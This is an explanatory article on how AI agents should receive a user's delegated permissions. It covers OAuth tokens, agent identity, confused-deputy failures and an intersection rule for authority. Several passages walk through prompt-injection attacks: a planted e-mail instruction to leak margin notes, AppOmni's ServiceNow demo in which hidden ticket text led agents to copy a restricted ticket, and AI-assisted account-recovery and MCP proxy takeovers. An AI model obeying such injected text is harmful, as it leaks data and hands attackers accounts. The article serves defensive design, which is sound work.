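# Delegating a User's Permissions to an AI Agent: Purpose, Resource, Operation, Audience, Duration and Further Delegation

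## Who is acting when an AI agent works for a user

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in other software, such as searching a database or sending an e-mail. An agent that does this for a person needs some of that person's permissions. Security engineers call this arrangement delegation, in which one principal gives part of its authority to another and both stay identifiable. A principal is any person, organisation or program whose authority can be identified, limited and recorded.

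People delegated tasks to software before language models existed, for example by letting a calendar app scan their appointments. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the mechanism for an AI agent need not be very different. But while clicking a button in an ordinary program leaves a clear record of what the user asked for, an agent may get a forwarded e-mail thread and a one-line request, and have to infer from these what the user has authorised. South (2025) calls this ambiguity a primary reason for new ways of identifying agents and granting them access in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard.

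### Mara, her assistant and the other parties

Suppose Mara is an account manager at a company whose customers include Acme. The company's customer database has a record on Acme containing the contract, correspondence and confidential margin notes, which show the company's profit margin on the account. Mara may read the whole record and write to Acme's contact, but she may not export records or disclose the margin notes. Acme's contract is coming up for renewal, so she asks an AI assistant for a renewal brief by Friday. The assistant writes the text and passes it to a second agent for formatting.

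Mara is the user. Her employer runs the assistant, so the employer chooses the model and decides which systems the assistant can reach. Elsewhere, an outside vendor might do that. The assistant is the agent, and the formatting program is a sub-agent, meaning an agent that takes its work from another agent. The customer database is the service that holds the data, and it has to allow or refuse each request without any record of the conversation in which Mara asked for the brief. The data is also about Acme's contact, whose name and letters are in the record. The contact has never dealt with the assistant and has no say in what it reads.

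An entitlement is a permission that a principal holds over a resource. Mara has an entitlement to read the Acme record. Her employer gave it to her for her work, along with the two prohibitions, so she cannot give the assistant more than she has. She also might not be allowed to pass on everything she has.

The assistant must pass two kinds of check before it can access the record. Authentication confirms who someone is, and authorization determines what that identity may do. South and colleagues add a third concept, auditability, by which they mean that all parties can verify that nobody has altered the claims and credentials involved. With an agent, authentication has two parts. The database must verify that the program making the request is the assistant, and that Mara is behind the request and meant to delegate this permission.

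### How OAuth admits a program without a password

Mara could give the assistant her password. The assistant could then do everything she can do, for as long as the password works. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, describes sharing personal and work credentials with agents as a common pattern, though it gives no figures.

OAuth 2.0 is the standard alternative. As Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes it, a third-party application gets limited access to a service after the user approves. The program ends up with a token, a digital credential that it presents to a service to show what it may do. A diagram from Oracle breaks the exchange into six steps, which in Mara's case run as follows:

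1. The assistant asks Mara for permission to read customer records.
2. Mara approves, and the assistant receives proof of her approval, usually a short-lived code.
3. The assistant sends that proof to the authorization server, the component that issues tokens.
4. The authorization server returns an access token.
5. The assistant presents the token to the customer database.
6. The database checks the token and returns the record.

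In the usual web version, Mara signs in on the authorization server's own page, so the assistant never handles her password. The token carries a scope, the set of actions it permits. In OAuth, "scope" also means the text label that names such a set, for example "customer.read". If the label covers every customer, the token does too, even if Mara intended something narrower.

Stealing a token is still worthwhile because many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief needs both. In September 2026, NIST issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

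OAuth also lets an application obtain access on its own behalf, without a user's approval. Mara's assistant might hold both a token from her and one of its own. Confused-deputy failures, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, arise from mixing these two sources of authority.

### Impersonation and delegation

A common form of token is the JSON Web Token, a short list of named fields with a digital signature from the server that issued it. Here is one that the assistant might present, without the fields for expiry and other details:

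```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "customer.read"
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, names the principal whose authority the token carries. This one names only Mara, and the assistant that presents it is impersonating her: it acts with a credential that shows the service only the other person. A delegation token has one more field:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" },
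  "scope": "customer.read"
}
```

The "act" (actor) field names the party that is acting. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can request a token for either impersonation or delegation, so an organisation that adopts it still has to choose between them.

With the first token, the database can check the signature and whether Mara may read the record. Its log will show that Mara read the Acme record at 10:14, just as it would if she had opened the record herself. Suppose the margin notes turn up in Acme's inbox a week later. The log names Mara, and she cannot show that the assistant did it. If she did it herself and blames the assistant, her employer cannot use the log to disprove her claim. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, and NIST notes that financial transactions and the sharing of health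 information particularly depend on it.

The second token lets the database check both whether Mara may read the record and whether this assistant may read it for her. Her employer could let Mara see the margin notes but withhold them from the assistant, or shut the assistant off while Mara goes on working. The log can also record both names. South makes the need for such logs a central argument for delegation, because services today often record an agent's request exactly as they would record the user's own.

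Even under impersonation, a record of who acted may exist outside the token. In an example on Token Protocol Explorer, a teaching site, the authorization server checks a field confirming that one user may impersonate another, then issues a token with no "act" field. That server could log the impersonation, but the service with the data receives a token identical to one the impersonated user might have obtained personally. An investigator would have to match the two sets of logs to find out who acted.

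An "act" field does not narrow the agent's powers, however. Both tokens above have the same scope and would give access to every customer record that Mara can read. The field also doesn't specify what sort of thing "renewal-assistant" is. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal to the internet's standards body, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify them. A database could therefore read the field correctly and still be unable to determine whether the actor is a colleague of Mara's or a language model. Representing actors is even harder when there are several in a chain, such as the assistant and its formatter.

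For some agents, the choice between the two tokens does not arise. An agent that operates Mara's browser while she is signed in uses her session. South warns that agents controlling visual interfaces bypass the authorization controls that organisations have built for requests between programs. An agent that runs on her laptop under her own user account has a similar effect, and NIST describes it as both impersonating the user and acting with broad access.

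Impersonation can do harm without an attacker or a dishonest user. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a fully capable doctor and opens all the patient's records, including a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video. It adds a stock caveat that it did not use all the information, but the physician overlooks it. If the credential had identified the agent and stated its limitations, the portal could have requested a human review. An "act" field alone would not be enough for this, because the portal would also need a description of what the agent can do.

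### An identity for the agent itself

The name in the "act" field is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. If any program can register as "renewal-assistant", the database's log could identify the wrong program. The agent software therefore needs a workload identity, which identifies the running program separately from the user it serves.

OAuth gives each program a client ID, but South considers this too weak to identify an agent. Some systems let any program register itself and receive an ID automatically. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data, took this approach. Automatic registration saves work when many agents connect to many services, but the resulting clients have no link to a developer or accountable organisation.

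A stronger method is SPIFFE, a framework that cloud operators use to identify software. The infrastructure that runs a program verifies its identity and issues it a short-lived cryptographic identity document, which renews automatically. The assistant could present this document to the authorization server, so it would not need a permanent secret that someone might copy. However, the method depends on control of the infrastructure. Mara's employer can vouch for a program on its own servers, but an outside company cannot inspect those servers and has no particular reason to trust them.

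An agent's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. If the employer swaps the model behind the assistant, it is unclear whether the database should treat it as the same principal. South wants agent identities to include details of the model, its version and its capabilities, so that services can take them into account. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) goes further and proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. Under that scheme, a new model would mean new claims to verify. A service would then know which software is calling, but could not conclude from this that the software will behave well.

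Identity can also disappear partway along a request. An agent often reaches a database through an intermediate MCP server, and MCP's authorization rules cover the link between the agent's side and that server. According to South, the link from the server to the database had no full standard in October 2025 and often relied on custom code. The agent might therefore identify itself properly to the server while the database receives only the server's key.

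The two main proposals broadly agree, but Tobin South led both, so their agreement is not independent support. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, with agents proving their delegated scope and remaining distinct from the user. He finds existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation while its user waits, but inadequate when an agent works across organisations, acts long after the request, or serves several people with different permissions at once. In the other proposal, South and colleagues say an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions its actions require. Mara's second token covers the user and the permissions, but would need an agreed label for the actor to show that it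 is an AI agent.

NIST has come to a similar view through a public consultation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to link user identities to agents and to tie logged actions to the software that performed them. Much of the draft consists of questions, including what information an agent's identity must contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. The project would begin with agents inside enterprises and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. By August, NIST said that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. It conceded that consumer services have a harder problem because they have little control over whose agents access them.

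None of this is a finished standard for agents. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the work as soliciting comments. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity layer beneath agents as "still maturing in its use and deployment" and said that users and agents already expect finer control from it than organisations have built.

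### Six limits on what the agent may do

An agent with a sound identity and a valid token can still do the wrong thing. One cause is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Suppose an old e-mail in the Acme record includes an instruction for any AI that reads it to copy the margin notes into its next message to Acme. The assistant might obey, and the notes would leak even though the database had checked and logged both names correctly. Booth and colleagues ask what could prevent such attacks and, separately, what could reduce the damage once one succeeds. A narrow delegation reduces the damage because an assistant that never received the margin notes cannot leak them.

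Mara could write her limits into the request and tell the assistant to keep the notes private. South and colleagues regard a strongly worded prompt as an unreliable restriction. They also criticise controls that exist only on the agent's side, because the service never learns of them and so cannot help to enforce them. The alternative is a grant, an explicit record of what the user delegates, which components outside the model can read and apply. For the renewal brief, Mara's grant would have to settle six things:

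- Purpose: the assistant may use the data to prepare Acme's renewal brief and for nothing else.
- Resource: it may use the Acme record, or named parts of it, and no other customer's.
- Operation: it may read the record, but may not change, delete or export it.
- Audience: only the customer database should accept the credential, and only named recipients should get the data.
- Duration: the permission ends on Friday, or earlier if the brief is done or Mara withdraws it.
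- Further delegation: the assistant may pass the formatter the text of the brief, but not its access to the record.

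## How mixing user and agent permissions produces confused-deputy failures

Besides the permissions Mara granted it, the assistant has its own, which her employer gave it so that it could serve the whole sales team. If it uses those to carry out Mara's requests, she can use it to do things the database wouldn't let her do directly. Engineers found this problem decades before language models, in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

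### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper, Norm Hardy describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls it "a nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details.

1. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
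2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its engineers had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained the company's billing file.
4. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and opened it.
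6. The debugging output overwrote the billing file, and Tymshare lost the information.

The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and nothing checked whether the customer did too. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, which had given it the licence. The programmers meant it to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the licence for statistics, but it had no way to specify which when it asked to open a file. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to whatever a program does, without the program choosing which permission it is using.

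*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, reduces the failure to four conditions. Let U be the user, D the deputy (the program acting for the user), and (o, r) a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when:

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the right;
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
- U sends D a request;
- D exercises the right as a consequence of that request.

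At Tymshare, the object was the billing file and the right was permission to write to it. The conditions don't include intent, so they could be met even if the customer wasn't an attacker.

Hardy considers several ways to fix the problem by having the compiler inspect the file name, and rejects each. The compiler could refuse files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. Similarly, an employer who connects a new tool to Mara's assistant may make a previously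 harmless type of request dangerous without changing the code that handles it.

Tymshare's fix was a command that let the compiler "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

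Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to that file to give. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and would have to specify that capability explicitly when writing statistics.

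This is harder to apply to an assistant because people refer to records by name. Mara types "Acme", and some component has to find the matching record and get access to it. If the component uses the assistant's own login, the name comes from Mara but the permission comes from the assistant, the same mismatch that occurred at Tymshare. If it uses Mara's authority and passes on a credential for that record alone, the assistant gets something close to Hardy's capability. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to older access rules sometimes lost more from the combination than they gained.

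### Four ways to combine Mara's permissions with the assistant's

Suppose the company has another customer, Birch, which one of Mara's colleagues handles. Mara isn't allowed to read Birch's record. The assistant's own account can read contracts and letters for both customers because it serves the whole team, but the employer doesn't let it read margin notes or send e-mail. The assistant also keeps a usage log, which no salesperson is allowed to edit. The union of the two sets of permissions contains everything that either Mara or the assistant is allowed to do, and the intersection contains only what both are allowed to do.

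| Permission | Mara | Assistant | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Acme's contract and letters | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read Acme's margin notes | yes | no | yes | no |
| E-mail Acme's contact | yes | no | yes | no |
| Read Birch's contract and letters | no | yes | yes | no |
| Write to the usage log | no | yes | yes | no |

If the assistant uses only its own authority, it signs in to the database under its own account, whoever is asking. This is easy to build, but it lets Mara read Birch's contract by asking for it. In a similar example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, and it runs the query. Everyone who can reach such an agent effectively has its permissions.

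Some MCP servers accept requests from anyone who can reach them over the network. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over MCP, and 3,233 of them required no credentials. Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a customer-management server that a company had meant for internal use, and anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

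**Mara's authority alone.** The assistant uses either Mara's signed-in browser session or a token that names only her. The database now refuses the request for Birch's contract, and Mara gets nothing she couldn't get herself. But the assistant can read the margin notes and e-mail Acme, which the employer had not allowed it to do, so an outsider who influences the assistant might obtain the notes. The assistant also can't write to its usage log unless the employer gives Mara write access, which would let her alter the record of her own requests.

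Under the **union** of their permissions, the assistant can do anything that either it or Mara may do, as in the compiler's case. A programmer can create this situation by accident, by giving the assistant two tokens and having the code try the assistant's own whenever the database rejects Mara's. Mara can then read about Birch, and the assistant can read the margin notes. The union also allows Birch's contract to be e-mailed to Acme, which neither could do alone because only the assistant may read the contract and only Mara may send the e-mail. Switching to tokens doesn't remove this problem. As *Proof-of-Continuity* points out, systems based on possession let a program use any token it holds, and do not by themselves require a connection between that use and the request behind it.

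Under the intersection of Mara's and the assistant's permissions, the assistant can read only Acme's contract and letters. The database refuses Birch's record because Mara may not read it, and the margin notes because the assistant may not. The contract and letters are enough for a renewal brief, but the assistant also loses access to its usage log, which it needs for its own work and which has nothing to do with Mara's permissions. It therefore needs a separate way to act as itself.

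### Account takeovers at Meta and through MCP proxies

A service that acts on its own authority for members of the public depends entirely on checking who is asking. Such a check failed at Meta in May 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords circulated on Telegram, and that someone then briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

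Meta confirmed in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that outsiders had exploited an AI-assisted account recovery system. The system would send a password reset link to an address the requester supplied, without properly checking that it matched the address on the account. The outsider could then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. This Week in Security, citing a filing in Maine, reported that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Some of them may not have been victims. Meta called its Nebraska count of 37 an upper bound because the owners might have made some of the logins themselves.

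The outsiders had no authority over these accounts, but the recovery system had the authority to issue reset links and used it on their behalf. Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, although early reports described people fooling a chatbot. Meta's explanation is plausible, though the company has an interest in protecting the tool's reputation. If the explanation is right, the same bug would have exposed accounts through an ordinary web form too, and a language model better at detecting suspicious requests would have been a poor substitute for the missing check.

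Another group of failures involves MCP proxies, which are servers that sit between many agents and an outside service, such as a payments company. Operators build them because few existing services allow the automatic registration that MCP long relied on. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers tested supported it. A proxy accepts these registrations itself and deals with the payments company under a single client ID, so all the agents appear to the payments company as one program.

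Suppose a shopkeeper connects a trusted agent through such a proxy and approves its access. The payments company may remember that approval so the shopkeeper doesn't have to repeat it. If an attacker then registers a program with the same proxy and persuades the shopkeeper to click a link, the payments company recognises the proxy's ID and doesn't ask again, so the attacker's program gets access to the shopkeeper's account. The proxy is the deputy here, and the shopkeeper's approval of the trusted agent has been mistaken for approval of the attacker's program.

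Obsidian Security found this weakness in several companies' servers in July and August 2025. On a server belonging to the payments company Square, a single click could expose a merchant's transaction history and bank details. Square's proxy had its own approval page but didn't ensure that the person who approved was the person whose account it then opened. Square's initial fix applied only to newly registered programs, so those already registered could still exploit the flaw. The companies had fixed the flaws by late September. A month later, GitLab Advisory Database's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) described a related problem that arose when developers combined FastMCP, a code library for building MCP servers, with Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID.

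The arrangement is common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 acted as intermediaries to another service. All 119 had at least one security flaw, but the researchers looked for nine types of flaw, so this result doesn't measure how many proxies are confused deputies. The sample is also unrepresentative because it excludes most of the 2,428 servers using OAuth, which either lacked automatic registration or could not be tested.

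To prevent this attack, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls for the proxy to obtain the user's consent separately for each program, on a page that names the program, lists the access it wants and shows where its credentials will go. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates automatic registration and, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, makes this consent mandatory for proxies with a fixed client ID. Intersecting the shopkeeper's permissions with the proxy's would not have stopped the attack, because both had access to the account. The shopkeeper had not granted the attacker's program that access.

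### The intersection rule

A safe rule therefore has to include the grant as well as the two parties' permissions. It also has to include the organisation's policy, because some prohibitions apply regardless of who is asking. An agent may carry out an action *a* for a user only if

*a* ∈ E ∩ G ∩ C ∩ P

where

- E is the set of actions the user is entitled to perform;
- G is the set the user has granted to this particular agent for this task;
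- C is the agent's own ceiling, the most that it may do for any user;
- P is the set that organisational policy allows.

Each set can block an action the others would allow. E stops Mara from reading Birch's contract through the assistant. If she also handles a customer called Cedar, she and the assistant are both permitted to read Cedar's record, but G blocks access because she granted it only for Acme's renewal. C keeps the margin notes from the assistant even if Mara's grant includes them by mistake. P might freeze every record involved in a lawsuit, including Acme's.

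When the assistant used its own account, any user could draw on its permissions. Here its permissions act as a ceiling, so they can only limit what it may do for each user. An employer can therefore set a high ceiling for an assistant that serves a hundred salespeople without giving any of them a new permission.

The rule must account for policy separately because the organisation and the user can disagree. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the organisation that deploys an agent as a separate principal. A user may ask for something that the organisation prohibits, and the organisation may equip an agent with tools that a particular user isn't entitled to use. A permission system that recognises only one principal will get one of these cases wrong.

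If the assistant hands work to another agent, that agent's limits also become part of the intersection. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes bounding an agent's effective authority by the whole chain of principals behind it, and says that this rules out the confused deputy by design. That is true of Hardy's version, in which the person making the request lacks the permission, but not of every failure now called a confused deputy.

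### When an outsider's text steers a valid permission

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that has legitimate authority but is manipulated by injected text into serving an attacker: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In this version, the user may hold every permission involved, but the instruction comes from the attacker, whose permissions nobody checks because the attacker never made a request to the system.

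The security company AppOmni demonstrated a confused-deputy failure in 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use to handle support tickets. Its researcher set up a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket containing hidden instructions for any AI agent that read it. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called in a more capable agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the first ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, the researcher got agents to send data out by e-mail and to make an attacker an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

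The agents ran with the administrator's privileges, which is the platform's default. The user was the administrator, so a check on whether the user was entitled to read the restricted ticket would have passed. The failure was that the agents treated text written by someone else as if it came from the person who started the task. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow considered this the intended behaviour but updated its documentation to explain the risks. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks. Its demonstration used accounts it had set up for the purpose, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often anyone has tried it.

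Involving another agent made the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a confused deputy failure in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Language models are particularly prone to this, it argues, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one, and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions.

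A narrower grant would also have helped. Categorising a ticket requires reading that ticket and setting its category, so a grant limited to those two actions would have blocked the copying. Instead, the administrator's agents had all of the administrator's permissions.

But a narrow grant doesn't prevent every confused-deputy failure. Suppose Mara's employer raises the assistant's ceiling so that it can e-mail customers, and Mara asks it to prepare the renewal brief and then write to Acme's contact to arrange a meeting. An old letter in the record tells any AI to attach its current draft to its next e-mail. The assistant does so, and the draft includes the lowest price Mara would accept. If the grant doesn't restrict what the e-mail may contain, the e-mail satisfies all four parts of the rule: Mara may write to the contact, she granted that permission, the assistant's ceiling includes it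 and no policy forbids it. Acme gets the price because the rule doesn't take into account why the assistant attached the draft.

A stricter version of the rule could count the letter's author as another principal and include that person's permissions in the intersection. This would have worked in the ServiceNow test, since the ticket's author couldn't read the restricted ticket. But it would be much too strict in Mara's case, because Acme's contact has no permissions in the company's database. The assistant would lose all its access as soon as it read the contact's letter, and could never write a brief from correspondence.

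Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two records and checking both before each action. One shows who passed authority to whom, which determines what the assistant is allowed to do for Mara. The other shows where each piece of content came from, which determines whether the text that prompted an action was allowed to prompt it. The assistant could then use the letter as material for the brief while ignoring its instruction about attachments. However, the letter's influence is difficult to trace through a language model, because everything the model reads can affect its next output. Marking all later output as influenced by the letter will raise many false alarms, and asking the model which text it relied on means trusting the component under attack.

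### When the assistant should act as itself

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate an agent's two roles. Kasselman, a security architect, and others from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta wrote it as a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body. Its model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent as a workload with its own identity. When the agent works for a user, the user's identity travels with the request as additional context.

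Under the draft, a token for reading Acme's record on Mara's behalf might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "client_id": "renewal-assistant",
  "scope": "customer.read"
}
```

A token for the assistant's own log might contain these:

```json
{
  "sub": "renewal-assistant",
  "client_id": "renewal-assistant",
  "scope": "usage-log.write"
}
```

The "client_id" field names the program in both cases, and only "sub" changes. The first token gives the database the same two names as a token with an "act" field would. The assistant must prove its own identity to get either this token or the one for its log, but it also needs Mara's approval to get this one. South's objection that a client ID is a weak form of identification applies much less here, because the draft has the agent back up the ID with a cryptographic credential and rejects permanent passwords for programs.

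The two tokens correspond to Hardy's two hats, and the assistant has to use the right one for each request. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues helps by requiring that the language model never have access to the credentials. Ordinary code outside the model must therefore attach the token, and a programmer can make that code use Mara's token for all of Mara's requests and stop if the database refuses it. The draft also requires the service to consider both identities when deciding on a request, and to log both. However, it does not prescribe the intersection rule, and it leaves the format of an organisation's policies out of scope. A database could follow the draft and still allow a request that only one of the two parties has permission to make.

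*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. AIMS, a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, is much more specific about identity binding than about delegation. It is also unfinished. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a successor document had replaced it by September 2026.

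An agent should use its own authority for work that belongs to the organisation rather than to any one user. Suppose the assistant checks every night for contracts that expire within 90 days and reminds the account managers, without any user asking it to. If the check ran on Mara's authority, it would miss Birch, it would stop when she left the company, and the database log would record the 3 a.m. reads as hers. The assistant should run the check on its own authority, with permission to read only customers' names, expiry dates and account managers.

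A task that a user requests should run on that user's authority, even when the user is away. If Mara asks for a fresh Acme brief every quarter, the task is still hers when the assistant produces the brief while she is asleep. If it ran on the assistant's own authority instead, a request that the database would reject during the day could succeed overnight.

An agent can also show users data that it collected under its own permissions. Suppose the assistant uses its own permissions to build a search index of all customer letters overnight, so that it can answer questions faster. When Mara later asks which customers have complained about prices, the assistant finds a letter from Birch in the index. The search never sends a request to the customer database, so the database can't refuse Mara access to the letter. To prevent this, the index has to store who may read each letter, and the search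 has to apply Mara's permissions before the assistant receives any results.

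## Why permission to read a record does not include permission to delegate its export

The intersection rule checks what Mara has granted to the assistant, but not whether she was entitled to grant it. People often hold permissions they may use but not delegate. Someone who rents a car may drive it, but usually may not lend it to a friend the rental company hasn't approved.

When Mara asks for the renewal brief, three questions need separate answers:

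1. May she do the act herself?
2. May she have the assistant do it for her?
3. May she authorise a different act, such as exporting the record or sending part of it to someone outside the company?

Under her employer's rules, the answers to the first two vary from act to act:

| Act | Mara herself | The assistant for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Read Acme's contract and letters | yes | yes |
| Read the margin notes | yes | no |
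| E-mail Acme's contact | yes | no |
| Export the record | no | no |

The third question arises because each row describes a different act. Permission to read the contract, or even to have the assistant read it, doesn't cover the act in the last row. A person may also be able to grant a permission they can't use themselves. For example, a database administrator might give salespeople access to the Acme record without being allowed to open it.

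*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* applies similar reasoning to an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records. It also needs permission to disclose them to another company if it processes them on that company's servers, and permission to share the draft if a second agent reviews it. The final delivery must also meet conditions on content, recipient and approval. If Mara's assistant used a model on a vendor's servers, asking it to summarise a letter would disclose the letter to the vendor, even if the summary never left Mara's screen.

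### The grant option in databases

Database designers separated the first two questions in the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how users shared tables in System R, an IBM research database. The person who created a table could grant others the right to read it, to insert, change or delete rows, or to drop the table. Each grant could include the "grant option", which let the recipient grant the same rights to others.

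Adapted to Mara's company, a grant without the option would look like this:

```
ADMIN: GRANT READ ON CUSTOMER TO MARA
MARA:  GRANT READ ON CUSTOMER TO ASSISTANT
```

The database lets Mara read the table but refuses her command to give someone else that right. The administrator granted her read access without adding "WITH GRANT OPTION", so she can't pass it on.

A user may be able to pass on some rights over a table but not others. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, one colleague gives user X the right to read a table, with the grant option, and another gives X the right to insert into it, without that option. X may read and insert, but may grant others only the right to read. System R therefore kept up to two entries for a user on each table, one for rights the user could grant and one for rights the user could only exercise.

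When someone tried to grant more than they could, System R compared the rights named in the command with those the person was able to grant, and gave the recipient only the overlap. The same calculation can supply the grant, G, in the intersection rule:

G = R ∩ D

where R is the set of actions Mara asks the assistant to perform and D is the set she may delegate to it. If she asks it to use the whole Acme record and may delegate only the contract and letters, the grant covers only the contract and letters. The assistant's own ceiling already kept it from the margin notes. With D in the rule, Mara also couldn't give the notes to a more powerful assistant with a higher ceiling.

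The grant option doesn't fully describe delegation to an agent, though. A System R user who received a right held it personally and could use it for any purpose, whereas the assistant is supposed to read the Acme record only for Mara and only for this brief. System R also let a grantor decide whether the recipient could pass on the right to read, but it had no separate right to export. Anyone who could read a table could copy the results, and Griffiths and Wade state that they don't try to stop an authorised user from copying data into a table that unauthorised people can read.

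### Originator control

An intelligence agency that shares a report with another often wants to decide who sees it next. US agencies mark such documents ORCON, for "originator controlled". The recipient may read the report but must ask the originator before releasing it further.

Richard Graubart argued in *On the Need for a Third Form of Access Control* (1989) that the two standard forms of access control did not meet this need. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who may read it, so a recipient who makes a copy becomes the owner of the copy and can share it. Under mandatory control, the system applies fixed levels such as "secret", which can't express one agency's decision about one report. Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security* reduces originator control to three rules:

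- The owner of a file cannot change who has access to it.
- A copy carries the same restrictions as the original.
- The originator can change the restrictions for any particular person and file.

However, an assistant usually reads several documents and writes a new one instead of making an exact copy. In *Beyond the Pale of MAC and DAC* (1990), McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo proposed that the original owner's control should persist when a program merges data or reads it and later writes it somewhere else. Suppose Acme supplied a technical drawing on condition that only the account team sees it, and the company's finance department restricts the margin notes to salespeople. A brief that draws on both should go only to people who meet both conditions, even if it quotes neither document.

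This is so strict that it could leave a harmless two-line summary with almost no permitted readers. It also works only if every system that holds a copy applies the restrictions. Once Mara's assistant sends the brief to an ordinary mailbox outside the company, Acme and the finance department can rely only on her employer's promises.

### View and extract rights in Microsoft's software

Microsoft's document protection lets an organisation separate permission to read a document from permission to use it in other ways. The organisation can encrypt the document and attach usage rights that define what each reader may do. The VIEW right lets a person open the document, EXTRACT lets them copy content out of it, including by screen capture, and EXPORT lets them save it as a different file.

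Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, works within the permissions of the person using it. According to Microsoft's documentation, that person needs both VIEW and EXTRACT before Copilot will return content from an encrypted document. Someone with VIEW alone can open and read the document but can't have Copilot summarise it, because a summary moves content out of the protected document and into a chat window or a new file.

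EXTRACT governs copying by hand as well as delegation. With these two rights alone, an organisation can't let Mara copy a paragraph herself while withholding the document from Copilot, or do the reverse. It needs a further policy aimed at Copilot, which Microsoft offers. The two rights still prevent the common mistake of assuming that an assistant may process whatever its user can see.
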